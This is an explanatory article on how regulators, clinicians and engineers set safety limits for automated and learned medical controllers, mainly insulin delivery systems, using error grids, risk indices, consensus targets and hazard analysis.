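# How experts set safe limits for learned medical controllers, and what general AI agents can borrow

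## What is a learned medical controller, and what is its safe operating envelope?

A medical controller is the part of a treatment device that uses measurements of a patient to calculate how much of a drug, a gas or some form of energy to deliver next, then adjusts the delivery without waiting for a person to approve it. Insulin pumps that adjust themselves to blood glucose are probably the best-known kind. In a learned controller, the rule for choosing the dose comes from data or simulation instead of being written by hand by engineers. A controller's operating envelope is the set of patients and conditions it may handle alone and how much it may deliver in each. Someone has to set this envelope in advance, whether the rule is learned or written by hand.

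In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates these products. Its nonbinding guidance for manufacturers, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), covers the whole class, from insulin pumps to machines that warm or cool a patient.

### The feedback loop

In an insulin system, a sensor under the skin, called a continuous glucose monitor, estimates the patient's blood glucose. The control algorithm compares that reading with a target and computes a dose, which a pump (the actuator) delivers. The sensor then detects the resulting change in glucose, and the cycle repeats, commonly every five minutes (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026, *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes*). Glucose is the controlled variable, the bodily quantity that the device is meant to keep in range. The equipment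 need not come from one maker. FDA treats some algorithms, such as Insulet's SmartAdjust, as software devices that connect to a separate pump and monitor.

In anaesthesia, the sensor can be a set of electrodes that record the brain's electrical activity, and the actuator can be a pump that infuses the anaesthetic. In breathing support, a pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen through the skin, and the ventilator changes the share of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes.

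The patient is the hardest component to characterise. People respond differently to the same dose, and one person's response can change with illness or time of day. Meals and exercise also affect glucose, and the controller does not control them. Injected insulin keeps acting long after the pump has delivered it, so a controller that kept dosing until glucose fell would give too much. The sensor also often measures a proxy for the quantity of interest. In newborns, as FDA notes, a device may have to rely on an oximeter's reading because continuous sampling of arterial blood may be impossible, and the oximeter and blood measurements can disagree.

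### From fixed rules to trained policies

The simplest controllers follow fixed rules. *Digital Health in Diabetes Care* describes earlier automated pumps, some of which suspended insulin when glucose was low and others when it was forecast to be low soon. Engineers can also use a whole decision table from clinical guidelines as the rule, but FDA points to a risk in doing so. Clinicians may have tested the table with one adjustment an hour, and software that runs it more often is giving a treatment nobody studied.

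Classical control replaces the table with a formula. The standard one is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the delivery rate $u$ from the gap $e$ between measured and target glucose:

$u = K_P\,e + K_I \int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$

The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. Engineers tune a constant for each term. PID is easy to inspect, but its weakness, according to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, is that it reacts only once glucose has left the target, which is late after a meal.

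Model predictive control (MPC) uses a mathematical model of how insulin and food affect glucose to forecast glucose levels. *From algorithm to alarm* describes how the software finds the insulin rate that minimizes the gap between forecast and desired glucose over a coming period. It typically delivers only the first step of that plan, then takes a new reading and solves the problem again. Engineers can include dose limits directly in the calculation, which is one reason the method suits medicine.

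An adaptive controller changes its own parameters during use. One example is the iLet Bionic Pancreas, a marketed insulin system that, according to FDA, starts from the user's body weight alone and needs no other dosing settings. Engineers wrote the form of its dosing rule and the procedure for updating it, so the iLet is adaptive but not a learned controller in the sense above. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) count adaptive algorithms as artificial intelligence. Their conclusion that "AI-assisted" dosing appears safe, drawn from seven randomised trials, therefore covers much more than trained networks.

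Learned controllers proper come in at least two sorts, and the difference matters for safety. The first sort imitates an existing algorithm. Researchers at the University of Virginia, whose earlier work led to the marketed Control-IQ system, trained a neural network to dose insulin and tested it against a comparison algorithm in fifteen adults in a hotel, for 20 hours per system. UVA Health's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that glucose stayed in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% with the comparison algorithm, which the trial record, Veeva's *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas*, identifies as the university's own predictive controller. The network cut computation sixfold. A later and much smaller network in the university's AIDANET system ran for a week in six adults. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of its small doses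 came within 0.0317 units of the original algorithm's, and that none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. The copy was close, but these figures don't show how far the other 1% of doses strayed, and a limit on the dose itself would cover those cases.

The second sort uses reinforcement learning. The software takes an action, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions (the policy) to collect the most reward over time. In *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, the environment is the patient, pump and sensor, and the action is an insulin dose. Researchers train in simulators or on past treatment records because nobody would let untrained software experiment on patients. They also have to build their view of danger into the reward. For example, the simulator in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution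 Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises low glucose more heavily than high glucose because low glucose is the more acute danger. But a policy can still earn a high total reward while occasionally incurring the penalty, so a limit has to come from outside the reward.

### What is in use and what is still research

The commercial insulin systems in Galeano and colleagues' review run on hand-designed algorithms. CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ use MPC, the MiniMed 780G uses PID, and MD-Logic uses fuzzy logic (graded if-then rules). Most current designs use MPC or combine prediction with rule-based safety constraints.

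Neural-network controllers are at a slightly earlier stage of development. Isaacs (2026) reported in *Diabetes Dialogue* in October that some had reached phase 3 trials, which are large, late-stage trials. AIDANET is still investigational, according to UVA Health's notice *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial Of AIDANET, An Automated Insulin Delivery Algorithm*, which recruits adults to wear it for four months.

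Reinforcement learning is further from clinical use. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tabulates how researchers tested such policies. They tested one for ventilators only on past hospital records, and one for type 1 diabetes only on simulated patients. A few policies were tested in people, including one for deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease and one for insulin dosing. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a feasibility trial of the insulin policy in 16 patients. Their mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (roughly 200 to 155 mg/dL), and none had severe low blood sugar. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the policy's effect from that of closer care. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning*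 (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) lists safety and training efficiency among the obstacles to clinical use.

A controller can be fully automated without using a learned policy. Most insulin systems are "hybrid", meaning the user announces meals and the device handles the rest. Galeano and colleagues write that every current system except the iLet needs carbohydrate entries, but that is out of date. CamAPS Liberty, a mode that works without carbohydrate counts or manual mealtime doses, received European approval in January 2026, as Close Concerns' *mylife and CamDiab introduce CamAPS Liberty fully closed-loop feature* reports. It is a more proactive version of the existing CamAPS algorithm rather than a learned policy.

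### The operating envelope

An envelope has three parts: a set $S$ of states in which automatic control may run, a set $A(s)$ of permitted actions for each state $s$ in $S$, and conditions for starting and stopping.

The most important feature of the envelope is that $A$ depends on $s$. In a hypothetical case, one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the reading is 200 and the target is 100. A correction of up to 2 units is defensible if no earlier insulin is still acting, but only 0.5 units if 1.5 units from an earlier dose have yet to act. A limit based on the glucose reading alone would permit four times the right dose in the second case. So the state has to include recent history, as well as the condition of the equipment and the patient's other treatments. For example, a loop that controls blood pressure and one that controls depth of anaesthesia disturb each other,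 and FDA recommends that designers characterise the interaction.

The device also works from an estimate of the patient's state. Pulse oximeters, for example, can lose accuracy at low oxygen saturations, so designers have to leave a margin for measurement error when they set a limit there.

FDA defines entrance criteria as the information about the patient, device and surroundings that a controller needs before an automatic mode begins. The iLet needs the user's body weight. The MiniMed Vivera, a successor to the 780G, needs the person's total daily insulin dose but no initial period of manual use, according to HCPLive's *MiniMed Vivera Algorithm* (2026). Exit criteria are the information that the device gives the user when the mode ends. Defining both as information rather than thresholds makes sense, because a nurse who takes over an infusion cannot dose safely without knowing how much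 drug the patient has already received.

A fallback mode is the state the device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. If a sensor comes loose, a drug controller might alert the user and continue at a predetermined rate. Stopping altogether is not always safe, since a patient under anaesthesia could wake. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any doses given by hand in the meantime, because those count towards the limits too.

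### Targets and alarms

The target is the value that the controller steers towards. Law (2025), in *FDA clears Insulet’s Omnipod 5 algorithm enhancements*, describes an update that lets users set their target between 100 and 150 mg/dL. Glucose of 190 after lunch is above any of those targets, yet the controller may be well inside its envelope and working as it should. Glucose can also be exactly on target when so much insulin has yet to act that no further dose is allowed.

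An alarm threshold is the point at which the device alerts a person. It need not match any limit on the dose, and a useful alarm comes earlier. FDA recommends a warning as the device approaches its limits, for example when delivery has stayed at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching the target. The guidance also describes how a good controller can hold blood pressure steady by giving more and more drug while the patient deteriorates. Because the pressure is steady, the pressure alarm doesn't sound. Under manual care, the falling pressure or the need to keep raising the dose would have alerted somebody. FDA therefore wants the display to show how much the device is delivering as well as the state of the patient.

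### The kinds of constraint

FDA lists four kinds of constraint for designers to consider, and adds that they do not all apply to every device.

The simplest safety limits are a minimum and maximum on what the controller delivers. A machine that controls oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never supply a mixture with less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air. Upper limits can come from a drug's official labelling, which may cap the infusion rate.

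A limit on the total delivered over time counts doses the body has not yet fully responded to. For insulin, this pending amount is called "insulin on board", which is the 1.5 units in the example above. Without such a limit, a controller can stack doses that are each reasonable alone but together cause dangerously low glucose an hour or two later.

Limits on the rate of change prevent abrupt swings. FDA illustrates this with the engineering concept of critical damping, which means tuning a system to return to its target as fast as it can without swinging back and forth. A controller for a drug that raises blood pressure could drive the pressure up and down indefinitely if it doubled the infusion at every low reading and halved it at every high one. Capping the size of each adjustment would limit these swings.

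Allowable overshoot and undershoot are limits on how far the system may go above or below its target. When a controller puts a patient to sleep, the anaesthesia can become deeper than intended before it settles. Because anaesthetics also lower blood pressure, this overshoot can make blood pressure drop too far.

Software can check a dose, a running total or a step size before the pump moves, and cut it back if necessary. These are therefore candidates for hard limits, which hold whatever dose the algorithm computes, or for a shield, a separate check that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Overshoot in the patient's response is harder to limit because it depends on how the individual patient reacts. The device can forecast it and engineers can test for it, but software cannot guarantee that it will stay within a limit.

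### Who sets the limits

Setting a safe operating envelope requires knowledge from several professions. Clinicians describe the accepted practice that the device will partly replace, the range of patients it will treat and the worst cases among them. Control engineers work out how delay, sensor error and variation between patients reduce the safety margin. Risk analysts trace how each hazard could lead to harm and record how the design addresses it.

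Human-factors specialists study the people around the device. If a fallback mode relies on a nurse, the safety calculation includes the time the nurse needs to notice, understand and act. The FDA asks manufacturers to account for complacency and for the loss of skills that people no longer practise.

Patients can change the target on some devices, and they also influence what counts as success. The 2026 roadmap from the charity Breakthrough T1D, which Isaacs discusses, includes validated patient reports among its criteria for fully automatic insulin systems, covering outcomes including diabetes distress and quality of life. Regulators set expectations for the whole process and review the evidence. The FDA drew on a 2015 workshop with manufacturers, clinicians and academics for its guidance, in which it makes no specific recommendations on machine learning but invites makers of learned controllers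 to discuss their design and test plans with the agency.

With many insulin systems, a clinician still enters the starting settings for each patient. MedTech Dive reports that Insulet, the maker of Omnipod, is developing a system meant to need neither initial settings from clinicians nor later adjustments, and plans to apply for US clearance in 2027. The algorithm's designers would then make decisions that clinicians used to make at the first appointment, and would make them long before knowing who the patient is.

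## How are experts' judgements of danger turned into numbers?

A tighter cap on insulin prevents some dangerous lows in blood glucose but leaves the patient with more hours of high glucose, so the engineer choosing the cap needs to know how many hours of high glucose are as bad as one hour of low glucose. Laboratory tests can't supply that figure, so it comes from elicitation, a structured way of collecting experts' judgements and turning them into numbers or rules. Blood glucose is the best-documented case because diabetes specialists have published both the questions they asked and how they used the answers.

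### Rating the danger of a wrong reading

Some of the earliest work concerned glucose meters. An error grid plots the meter's reading against the true glucose and is divided into zones by how dangerous it would be to act on the reading. The size of an error is a poor guide to that danger. A person whose glucose is 60 mg/dL when the meter shows 130 won't eat the sugar they need. If their glucose is 130 and the meter shows 60, they will eat sugar they don't need. Both readings are wrong by 70 mg/dL, but the first is probably more dangerous.

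Two such grids, Clarke's from 1987 and Parkes's from 1994, were already in use when the FDA asked for another. The agency was handling recalls of inaccurate meters and wanted to know how much risk the inaccuracy posed, according to Healio's *New error grid better tailored to assess CGM accuracy* (2025). The Diabetes Technology Society, a professional body, responded with the Surveillance Error Grid in 2014.

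*Computing the Surveillance Error Grid Analysis* (Kovatchev, Wakeman and Breton, 2014) describes how its developers built the grid. They wrote four patient scenarios, two about type 1 diabetes and two about type 2, and surveyed 206 diabetes clinicians. Each clinician answered for two scenarios, which gave 412 sets of answers.

The clinicians first divided the glucose scale into five ranges according to the right response: emergency treatment for low glucose, sugar by mouth, no action, insulin (or exercise and less food), and emergency treatment for high glucose. They then rated the risk of mismatches between the reading and the true value, from 0 (no risk) to 4 (extreme risk). For example, the reading might call for insulin when the true value calls for sugar.

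One clinician's answers for one scenario consist of a five-by-five table of ratings and the boundaries of five ranges. The developers paired every true value with every reading, using whole numbers from 20 to 600 mg/dL for both. For each pair, they worked out the rating that each clinician's answers implied and averaged the ratings over all 412 sets of answers. The range contains 581 whole numbers, so the resulting matrix holds 581 × 581 = 337,561 risk values.

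Averaging the clinicians' ratings makes the matrix smooth. Suppose half the clinicians end the "sugar by mouth" range at 70 mg/dL and half end it at 80. When a true value of 75 reads as 100, the first half see no error in treatment and rate the error 0, while the second half see a missed treatment and might rate it 2. The matrix then shows 1, a rating nobody gave. Its fine detail comes from differences between clinicians, and doesn't mean that any of them can tell the danger of 74 from that of 75.

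To assess a meter, an investigator takes paired readings, looks up each pair and counts how many fall in each of eight risk zones. To set a pass mark, Kovatchev and colleagues simulated meters that just met the international accuracy standard, under which 95% of readings must be within 15 mg/dL of the true value when it is below 100 mg/dL, or within 15% when it is above. About 3.2% of the simulated readings fell outside the no-risk zone, so they suggested classing any meter with that share or more as insufficiently accurate. The pass mark therefore came from an existing engineering standard. The clinicians had supplied the risk ratings, but nobody had asked them how much total risk would be acceptable.

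Machine-learning researchers have since adopted the matrix. *Blood Glucose Prediction with Variance Estimation Using Recurrent Neural Networks* scores a neural network by looking up the risk of each forecast, given the glucose value that followed, and averaging those risks. This is better than treating all errors alike, but it applies the clinicians' judgements beyond what they rated. They rated readings that a patient acts on immediately, whereas a forecast can leave time for a correction.

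### What the 2024 grid changed

In 2024 the society replaced the grid. Klonoff, Freckmann and Pleus (2024) report in *The Diabetes Technology Society Error Grid and Trend Accuracy Matrix* that 89 experts smoothed the old zone borders into straight lines and settled on five zones, from A (no risk) to E (extreme risk). The same zones now apply to fingerstick meters and to the continuous monitors that feed automated pumps. The experts appear to have worked from the 2014 zones instead of repeating the survey. The effect on individual readings was small. In data from 18 meters, 2.6% of readings moved from zone A to zone B and 2.6% moved the other way.

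The larger change was a second chart, for trends. Continuous monitors also show how fast glucose is rising or falling, and many pumps use that rate to set insulin doses. The experts sorted errors in the rate into five risk categories. According to Healio, slightly understating a change poses mild risk and slightly overstating it poses moderate risk, while greatly understating a rise poses high risk and greatly overstating it poses extreme risk. It makes sense to rate overstating a rise as riskier, because a person or pump will give more insulin when the monitor shows glucose rising fast.

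The experts also related the grid to the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average percentage gap between sensor and reference, which manufacturers usually quote. Having 90% of readings in zone A corresponds to a MARD of about 10%. But the two measures can give different impressions of how safe a sensor is. In *Accuracy of continuous glucose monitoring during noncardiac surgery*, sensors had a MARD of 18% before surgery and 12% the morning after, yet more than 98% of readings fell in the low-to-moderate risk zones throughout. I would be wary of taking reassurance from those zones during the operation itself, because one of the five responses behind the original ratings was sugar by mouth, which a patient under anaesthesia can't swallow.

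### Ranking two weeks of glucose

An error grid covers one reading at a time. To compare two controllers, or two settings of one controller, researchers need a score for what happened to the patient over days or weeks. The usual score is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. This score counts an hour at 50 mg/dL the same as an hour at 200.

In *A Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) of Hypoglycemia and Hyperglycemia*, Klonoff, Wang and colleagues (2023) set out to build a score that weighs those hours as clinicians do. They collected 14-day glucose tracings from 225 adults who used insulin, and recruited 330 clinicians from six continents who each reviewed at least 20 tracings a month. The clinicians ranked the tracings from best to worst without being told what to look for.

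Nobody can rank 225 charts at once, and clinicians in pretests managed five at a time, so the researchers used a balanced incomplete block design. A block is the group of charts that one person ranks together. The design is "incomplete" because each block contains only some of the charts, and "balanced" because every pair of charts shares a block equally often. For example, seven charts labelled A to G fit into seven blocks of three: ABC, ADE, AFG, BDF, BEG, CDG and CEF. Every pair appears together exactly once, so no chart looks good merely because it was repeatedly compared with the worst one.

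Suppose there are $v$ items in blocks of $k$, each item appears in $r$ blocks and each pair meets $\lambda$ times. An item has $k-1$ companions in each of its $r$ blocks, and it has to meet each of the other $v-1$ items $\lambda$ times, so

$\lambda(v-1) = r(k-1)$

Klonoff and colleagues report that each block held five tracings, each tracing appeared in 22 blocks, and each pair of tracings appeared together twice. Those numbers imply 45 tracings, not 225. For every pair among 225 tracings to appear together twice, each tracing would have needed 112 blocks. The reported figures fit five separate sets of 45 tracings, each balanced within itself. If the researchers did this, average ranks from different sets are comparable only to the extent that the sets held similar mixes of patients. Either way, the workload was light, with 990 blocks in total, or three per clinician.

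The researchers averaged each tracing's 22 rankings and converted the averages to percentiles, from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). They then looked for a formula to predict the percentile from seven standard measures of glucose. They dropped mean glucose and variability, which largely duplicated other measures, and time in range, which is whatever remains after the four out-of-range percentages. Linear regression on those four gave the weights:

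$\text{GRI} = 3.0\,V_{\text{low}} + 2.4\,L + 1.6\,V_{\text{high}} + 0.8\,H$

Each variable is the percentage of time that glucose spends in a given range: $V_{\text{low}}$ is below 54 mg/dL, $L$ is from 54 to below 70, $H$ is above 180 and up to 250, and $V_{\text{high}}$ is above 250. The index is capped at 100. Under these weights, an hour of very low glucose counts as much as 3.75 hours of moderately high glucose.

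Two hypothetical patients show the effect:

| | Very low | Low | High | Very high | In range | GRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 2% | 8% | 20% | 0% | 70% | 41.2 |
| Patient B | 0% | 0% | 30% | 0% | 70% | 24.0 |

Patient A scores 3.0 × 2 + 2.4 × 8 + 0.8 × 20 = 41.2, and Patient B scores 0.8 × 30 = 24. Among real tracings with about 70% of time in range, the clinicians' percentile also varied widely, from 25 to 62.

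The index explained 90% of the variance in the clinicians' percentiles, compared with 82% for time in range alone. A model that combined time in range with time below range, two measures clinicians already use, explained 89%, so most of the gain comes from counting low glucose separately.

David Klonoff, who led the project, thinks the index could be useful for designing insulin algorithms. Healio's *Glycemia risk index provides new tool for assessing glycemic control* (2022) reports that developers can use it to calculate whether clinicians would see an overall improvement when a change reduces low blood sugar but increases high blood sugar.

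That works for comparing designs, but it's a risky way to set a limit. Suppose a loose insulin cap leaves patients' glucose very low 1% of the time, low 3%, high 20% and very high 5%, for a score of 34.2. A tight cap cuts very low time to 0.2% and low time to 1%, but raises high time to 24% and very high time to 9%, for a score of 36.6. The loose cap gets the better, lower score, even though it allows five times as much very low glucose. Any weighted sum allows such trade-offs, as does a reward in reinforcement learning, so a designer has to set an absolute limit on very low glucose as a separate constraint.

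### Targets from a consensus panel

Consensus panels turn experts' judgements into constraints. A panel usually reviews the evidence, drafts statements and votes on them. Many use the Delphi method, in which members vote in rounds and the organisers revise the statements between rounds. For example, in the Saudi panel described in *Use of continuous glucose monitoring in non-intensively managed type 2 diabetes*, 12 physicians met online, commented on draft statements and voted twice.

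The best-known result in diabetes is the set of time-in-range targets that an international panel published in 2019. *Increased Derived Time in Range Is Associated with Reduced Risk* summarises the advice that most people should spend more than 70% of the time in range, or about 17 hours a day. The target may be lower for older people and others at high risk of severe low blood sugar, because avoiding lows may matter more for them. The Japanese *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* lists the limits for high blood sugar as less than 25% of the time above 180 mg/dL and less than 5% above 250. For low blood sugar, the international panel allowed less than 4% of the time below 70 and less than 1% below 54.

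With separate limits, experts can detect problems that the single percentage doesn't show. Patients A and B are both at the 70% threshold, but A spends 10% of the time below 70 mg/dL, and B spends 30% above 180. Each exceeds a different limit, and a better result on another measure can't make up for that. Intensive-care specialists have set ranges for breathing support in a similar way.

Sharp thresholds are arbitrary near the cutoff. A patient with 3.9% of time below 70 passes and one with 4.1% fails, although their risks are practically the same. Nunnally and Kellis examined four datasets and argue that round numbers and sharp thresholds lead to statistically suboptimal treatment decisions. They also acknowledge that guidelines use them because a simple rule is easier to apply consistently. That reason is weaker for a device, since software can follow a curve as easily as a round number.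 But people have to check the limit too, which I think is still a decent argument for keeping it simple.

### Starting from what could go wrong

Surveys and panels start from the state of the patient, while hazard analysis starts from ways the device could fail. The main standard for hazard analysis is ISO 14971, the international standard on managing the risks of medical devices. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

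The manufacturer gathers engineers, clinicians and others who know how people use the device. They list the hazards and trace how each could injure someone. In an insulin system, a sensor might read far too high at night. The controller then gives insulin the person doesn't need, the person sleeps through the alarm, and their glucose falls until they have a seizure. The team estimates the probability that the dangerous situation arises and the probability that it then leads to injury. If the sensor misreads this badly on one night in 10,000, and one such night in 20 ends in a seizure, the risk is one in 200,000 per night. With 100,000 users, that means roughly 180 seizures a year.

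The team then compares the risk with the manufacturer's acceptance criteria, because the standard doesn't set an acceptable level. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer first tries to make the design itself safer, then adds protective measures, and relies on warnings last. For example, a cap on overnight insulin makes injury less likely once the sensor has failed, while a check that rejects implausible readings makes the dangerous situation itself less likely.

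This is the most direct method for setting an operating envelope, because each entry leads to a particular limit, check or alarm, and other engineers can see why it is there. A GRI of 41 doesn't establish which dose a pump should refuse. But the analysis covers only the failures that somebody thought of, and its probabilities may be guesses, particularly for a new device. Researchers have also applied the approach to learned policies, by writing hazard scenarios for software that recommends sepsis treatment.

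Error grids can inform this process. *Constructing and Interpreting an Error Grid for Quantitative Measurement Procedures*, a guideline from the laboratory standards body CLSI, describes a grid as relating measurement errors to treatment errors that may harm patients. The grid therefore helps to estimate the severity of each error, and testing the sensor shows how often each one occurs.

### Does rated danger predict harm?

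Neither the Surveillance Error Grid nor the GRI was built from records of what later happened to patients. Klonoff and colleagues call this the most important limitation of the GRI. Williams, Rand and colleagues, including Klonoff, reviewed 36 glucose measures in *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* (2026) and found that many of the newer and composite ones still lack a clear relationship to clinical outcomes. The criteria that physicians write for scoring chatbots' medical answers have the same limitation, since expert approval isn't evidence that patients do better.

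The developers of the GRI reply that it is very likely linked to long-term complications, because time in range is linked to them and the GRI correlates strongly with time in range (−0.91). The link between time in range and complications has reasonable support. *Can continuous glucose monitoring-derived glycemic variability predict retinal neurodegeneration earlier than HbA1c* cites a study of 808 people with type 1 diabetes in which more time in range went with fewer complications of the eyes, kidneys and nerves. It also cites a reanalysis of a landmark trial in which time in range was linked to eye disease about as strongly as HbA1c, the standard blood test of average glucose. The Japanese statement describes a review of 11 studies in type 2 diabetes with similar overall findings, though not every study agreed.

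But this argument covers only half of the index. In the 225 tracings, the correlation between time in range and time below range was 0.01. Evidence about time in range is therefore mostly evidence about high glucose, and it can't justify the weights of 3.0 and 2.4 on low glucose, which matter most for an insulin limit. The DEVOTE trial in type 2 diabetes did link more time in range to fewer severe lows, but that analysis was done after the fact and didn't test the weights.

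Newer studies compare the GRI with early signs of disease. *The Glycemia Risk Index (GRI) as a Biomarker for Subclinical Endothelial Dysfunction*, for example, looks at the lining of blood vessels in type 1 diabetes. It examines patients at a single point in time, so it can't show that a high score comes before the damage.

Support for the GRI goes further than this evidence justifies. *Integrating the Glycemia Risk Index Into Clinical Practice and Research* (Umpierrez, Shah and Brady, 2026) reports that an expert panel unanimously recommended that makers of glucose monitors add the GRI to their software for insulin users. The paper also describes the index as a reference for AI models meant to match clinicians' assessments of tracings. A model that matched the index perfectly could still repeat any mistakes the clinicians made.

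Error grids have a better defence. Kovatchev and colleagues point out that a wrong reading doesn't always lead to wrong treatment, which also depends on the patient's experience and the situation. They consider expert opinion the best way to bring all of this together. I find this convincing for rare and severe errors, since the alternative is to wait until enough people have been hurt to count them. It's less convincing for common, mild errors, where researchers could check the ratings against treatment records.

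### What averaging hides

In the published evidence, groups of experts agree rather well. *The surveillance error grid* (2014) reports no significant differences between clinicians who treat adults and those who treat children, or between four types of clinician. Clinicians inside and outside the United States drew slightly different boundaries, but the organisers judged the gap too small to justify separate grids. The boundaries were also similar for type 1 and type 2 diabetes. *The Progress of Glucose Monitoring* explains that the older Parkes method had used a separate grid for each type because people with type 2 were thought to tolerate larger errors.

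Groups can agree on average while the individuals within them don't. The GRI's correlation of 0.95 is with the average of 22 rankings, and averaging removes most of the disagreement before the comparison begins. If rankings by any two clinicians correlated at $\rho$, the average of $n$ clinicians would correlate with the average of another $n$ at

$\frac{n\rho}{1+(n-1)\rho}$

With $\rho = 0.5$, which is only moderate agreement, and $n = 22$, the result is 0.96. The correlation with the average can therefore be high even when clinicians disagree considerably with each other.

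Disagreement among the experts may be the most useful information for someone setting a hard limit. An average risk of 2 could mean that every clinician chose 2, or that half chose 0 and half chose 4. In the second case, half the experts see extreme danger, and a cautious designer would want to know why before allowing what they rated. Averaging the ratings of a large panel reduces the effect of one careless or eccentric clinician, but half the panel can't be dismissed as eccentric, and the average is the same in both cases. One remedy is to publish the spread of ratings next to the average and base limits on the higher risk ratings.

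The GRI also averages over time. Five hours below 54 mg/dL in one night is about 1.5% of two weeks and adds 4.5 points. Sixty separate five-minute dips add the same amount, although the long episode is probably far more dangerous. An hour at 53 mg/dL also counts the same as an hour at 35. Klonoff and colleagues say that the index is a screening score, that it does not replace the individual measures, and that it ignores the time of day.

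Within a group of patients, those with more of one danger can have better overall scores. *Association of the Glycemia Risk Index With Glycemic Metrics and Sensor Usage* examined 147 children in Saudi Arabia who rarely had low glucose. Those with more time below range tended to have slightly better scores, probably because they also had less high glucose, which dominated the index. Healio's *Glycemia Risk Index bests time in range in assessing hypoglycemia for adults* (2023) reports that adults with more time below range had higher (worse) scores, regardless of their time in range. These findings are compatible because more low glucose always raises the score if everything else is held constant, which is rarely the case in real groups. The index's developers recommend showing the low and high components separately, which largely solves this problem.

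### Who was left out

Patients had little say in these numbers. According to *Experimental and probabilistic model validation of ultrasonic MEMS transceiver*, 28 non-clinicians also took part in the 2014 survey. But the grid is based on 412 sets of answers, exactly two for each of the 206 clinicians, so the average doesn't seem to include the non-clinicians' answers. This could matter because the ratings assume that patients act on their readings as clinicians would. In one survey, about half of people with type 2 diabetes said they wouldn't act on a high reading, however high it was.

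The panel in *From guidelines to practice*, on treating type 2 diabetes in Egyptian primary care, was narrower still. It consisted of 13 professors, with no dietitians, diabetes educators or primary care doctors from outside universities. The organisers explain that they wanted guidance aimed at physicians and that they drew on studies from primary care clinics, but only the professors voted. The international time-in-range panel did better by including people with diabetes.

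The Diabetes Technology Society paid for the GRI study without outside funding, but many of the authors have consulted for, or received research money from, companies that make glucose monitors and pumps. These ties are mainly a reason for caution about recommendations that every monitor should display the GRI. They don't show bias in the rankings, which came from 330 people looking at tracings in an identical format.

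The GRI tracings also came only from adults in clinical trials, and the developers warn against using the index for children or in pregnancy until it has been validated for those groups. When a group differs enough, specialists can collect new ratings for it. UK doctors did this for children with congenital hyperinsulinism, whose bodies make too much insulin, so that low glucose is the main danger. *The hypoglycaemia error grid* describes how they sent a questionnaire to the consultants at the country's specialist centres and averaged the ratings over 10,000 combinations of readings. Newborns still have no grid, and *Evaluation of commercial point-of-care glucometers for detection and monitoring of neonatal hypoglycemia* warns that the existing grids may set the wrong accuracy standard for meters used on them.

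## How are limits set for insulin delivery?

Marketed insulin systems use caps, cut-offs and timers based on judgements about danger, and most of these limits restrict giving insulin more tightly than withholding it. For example, Omnipod 5, Insulet's tubeless pump, has a calculator for boluses, which are single doses, as opposed to the continuous background supply, or basal insulin. The calculator can suggest up to 30% more insulin to correct a high reading if glucose is rising fast, but up to 100% less if glucose is falling fast, according to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025).

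### Why the limits are lopsided

Insulin delivered under the skin keeps lowering glucose for several hours and can't be removed. A pump that has delivered too much can only stop adding more, so the person has to eat sugar or someone else has to give them glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. Someone who is asleep and alone may get neither, and within hours their glucose can fall far enough to cause seizures, unconsciousness or death. If a dose is too small, there is usually time to give more.

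Too little insulin can also be fatal. Insulet warns that falsely high sensor readings can cause a fatal overdose, and that falsely low readings can make the pump withhold insulin until the user develops diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Pumps carry only fast-acting insulin, so the body has little reserve once delivery stops.

In the main trial of Control-IQ, Tandem Diabetes Care's algorithm, 112 people used it for six months. None had severe low glucose, and one had ketoacidosis. Innolitics (2019), a consultancy that republishes FDA documents, attributes the ketoacidosis to a failed infusion set, the part that carries insulin from the pump into the body. No limit on the dose would have helped, because the insulin wasn't reaching the patient.

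Designers therefore let a pump cut automatic delivery to zero in one step, but they limit how long it can stay there.

### Caps on the dose

When Control-IQ forecasts glucose above 180 mg/dL, it can give a correction dose without the user's approval. It gives 60% of the dose it calculates, up to 6 units and no more than once an hour, according to DiabetesNet's *Tandem t slimX2 with Control IQ*. Cambridge University Hospitals report the same percentage and add that the correction comes only after background delivery has reached its maximum.

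That maximum is loose. DiabetesNet puts it at half the person's daily insulin within two hours, and no more than 15 units an hour. Someone who uses 40 units a day could therefore receive 20 units in two hours, enough to lower their glucose by 1,000 mg/dL if each unit lowers it by 50. This cap limits the damage from a major fault, but everyday protection has to come from safeguards that act sooner.

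Omnipod 5 has a tighter cap that depends on the person. Its algorithm starts from a baseline rate calculated from recent insulin use and can raise delivery to at most 400% of that rate, according to a comparison by the diabetes educators' association, ADCES (2026). With a baseline of 0.6 units an hour, or 0.05 units every five minutes, the most it can give automatically is 0.2 units every five minutes. A separate setting, which can be as high as 30 units, limits each bolus the user requests. The calculator also rejects a carbohydrate entry that would produce a larger dose.

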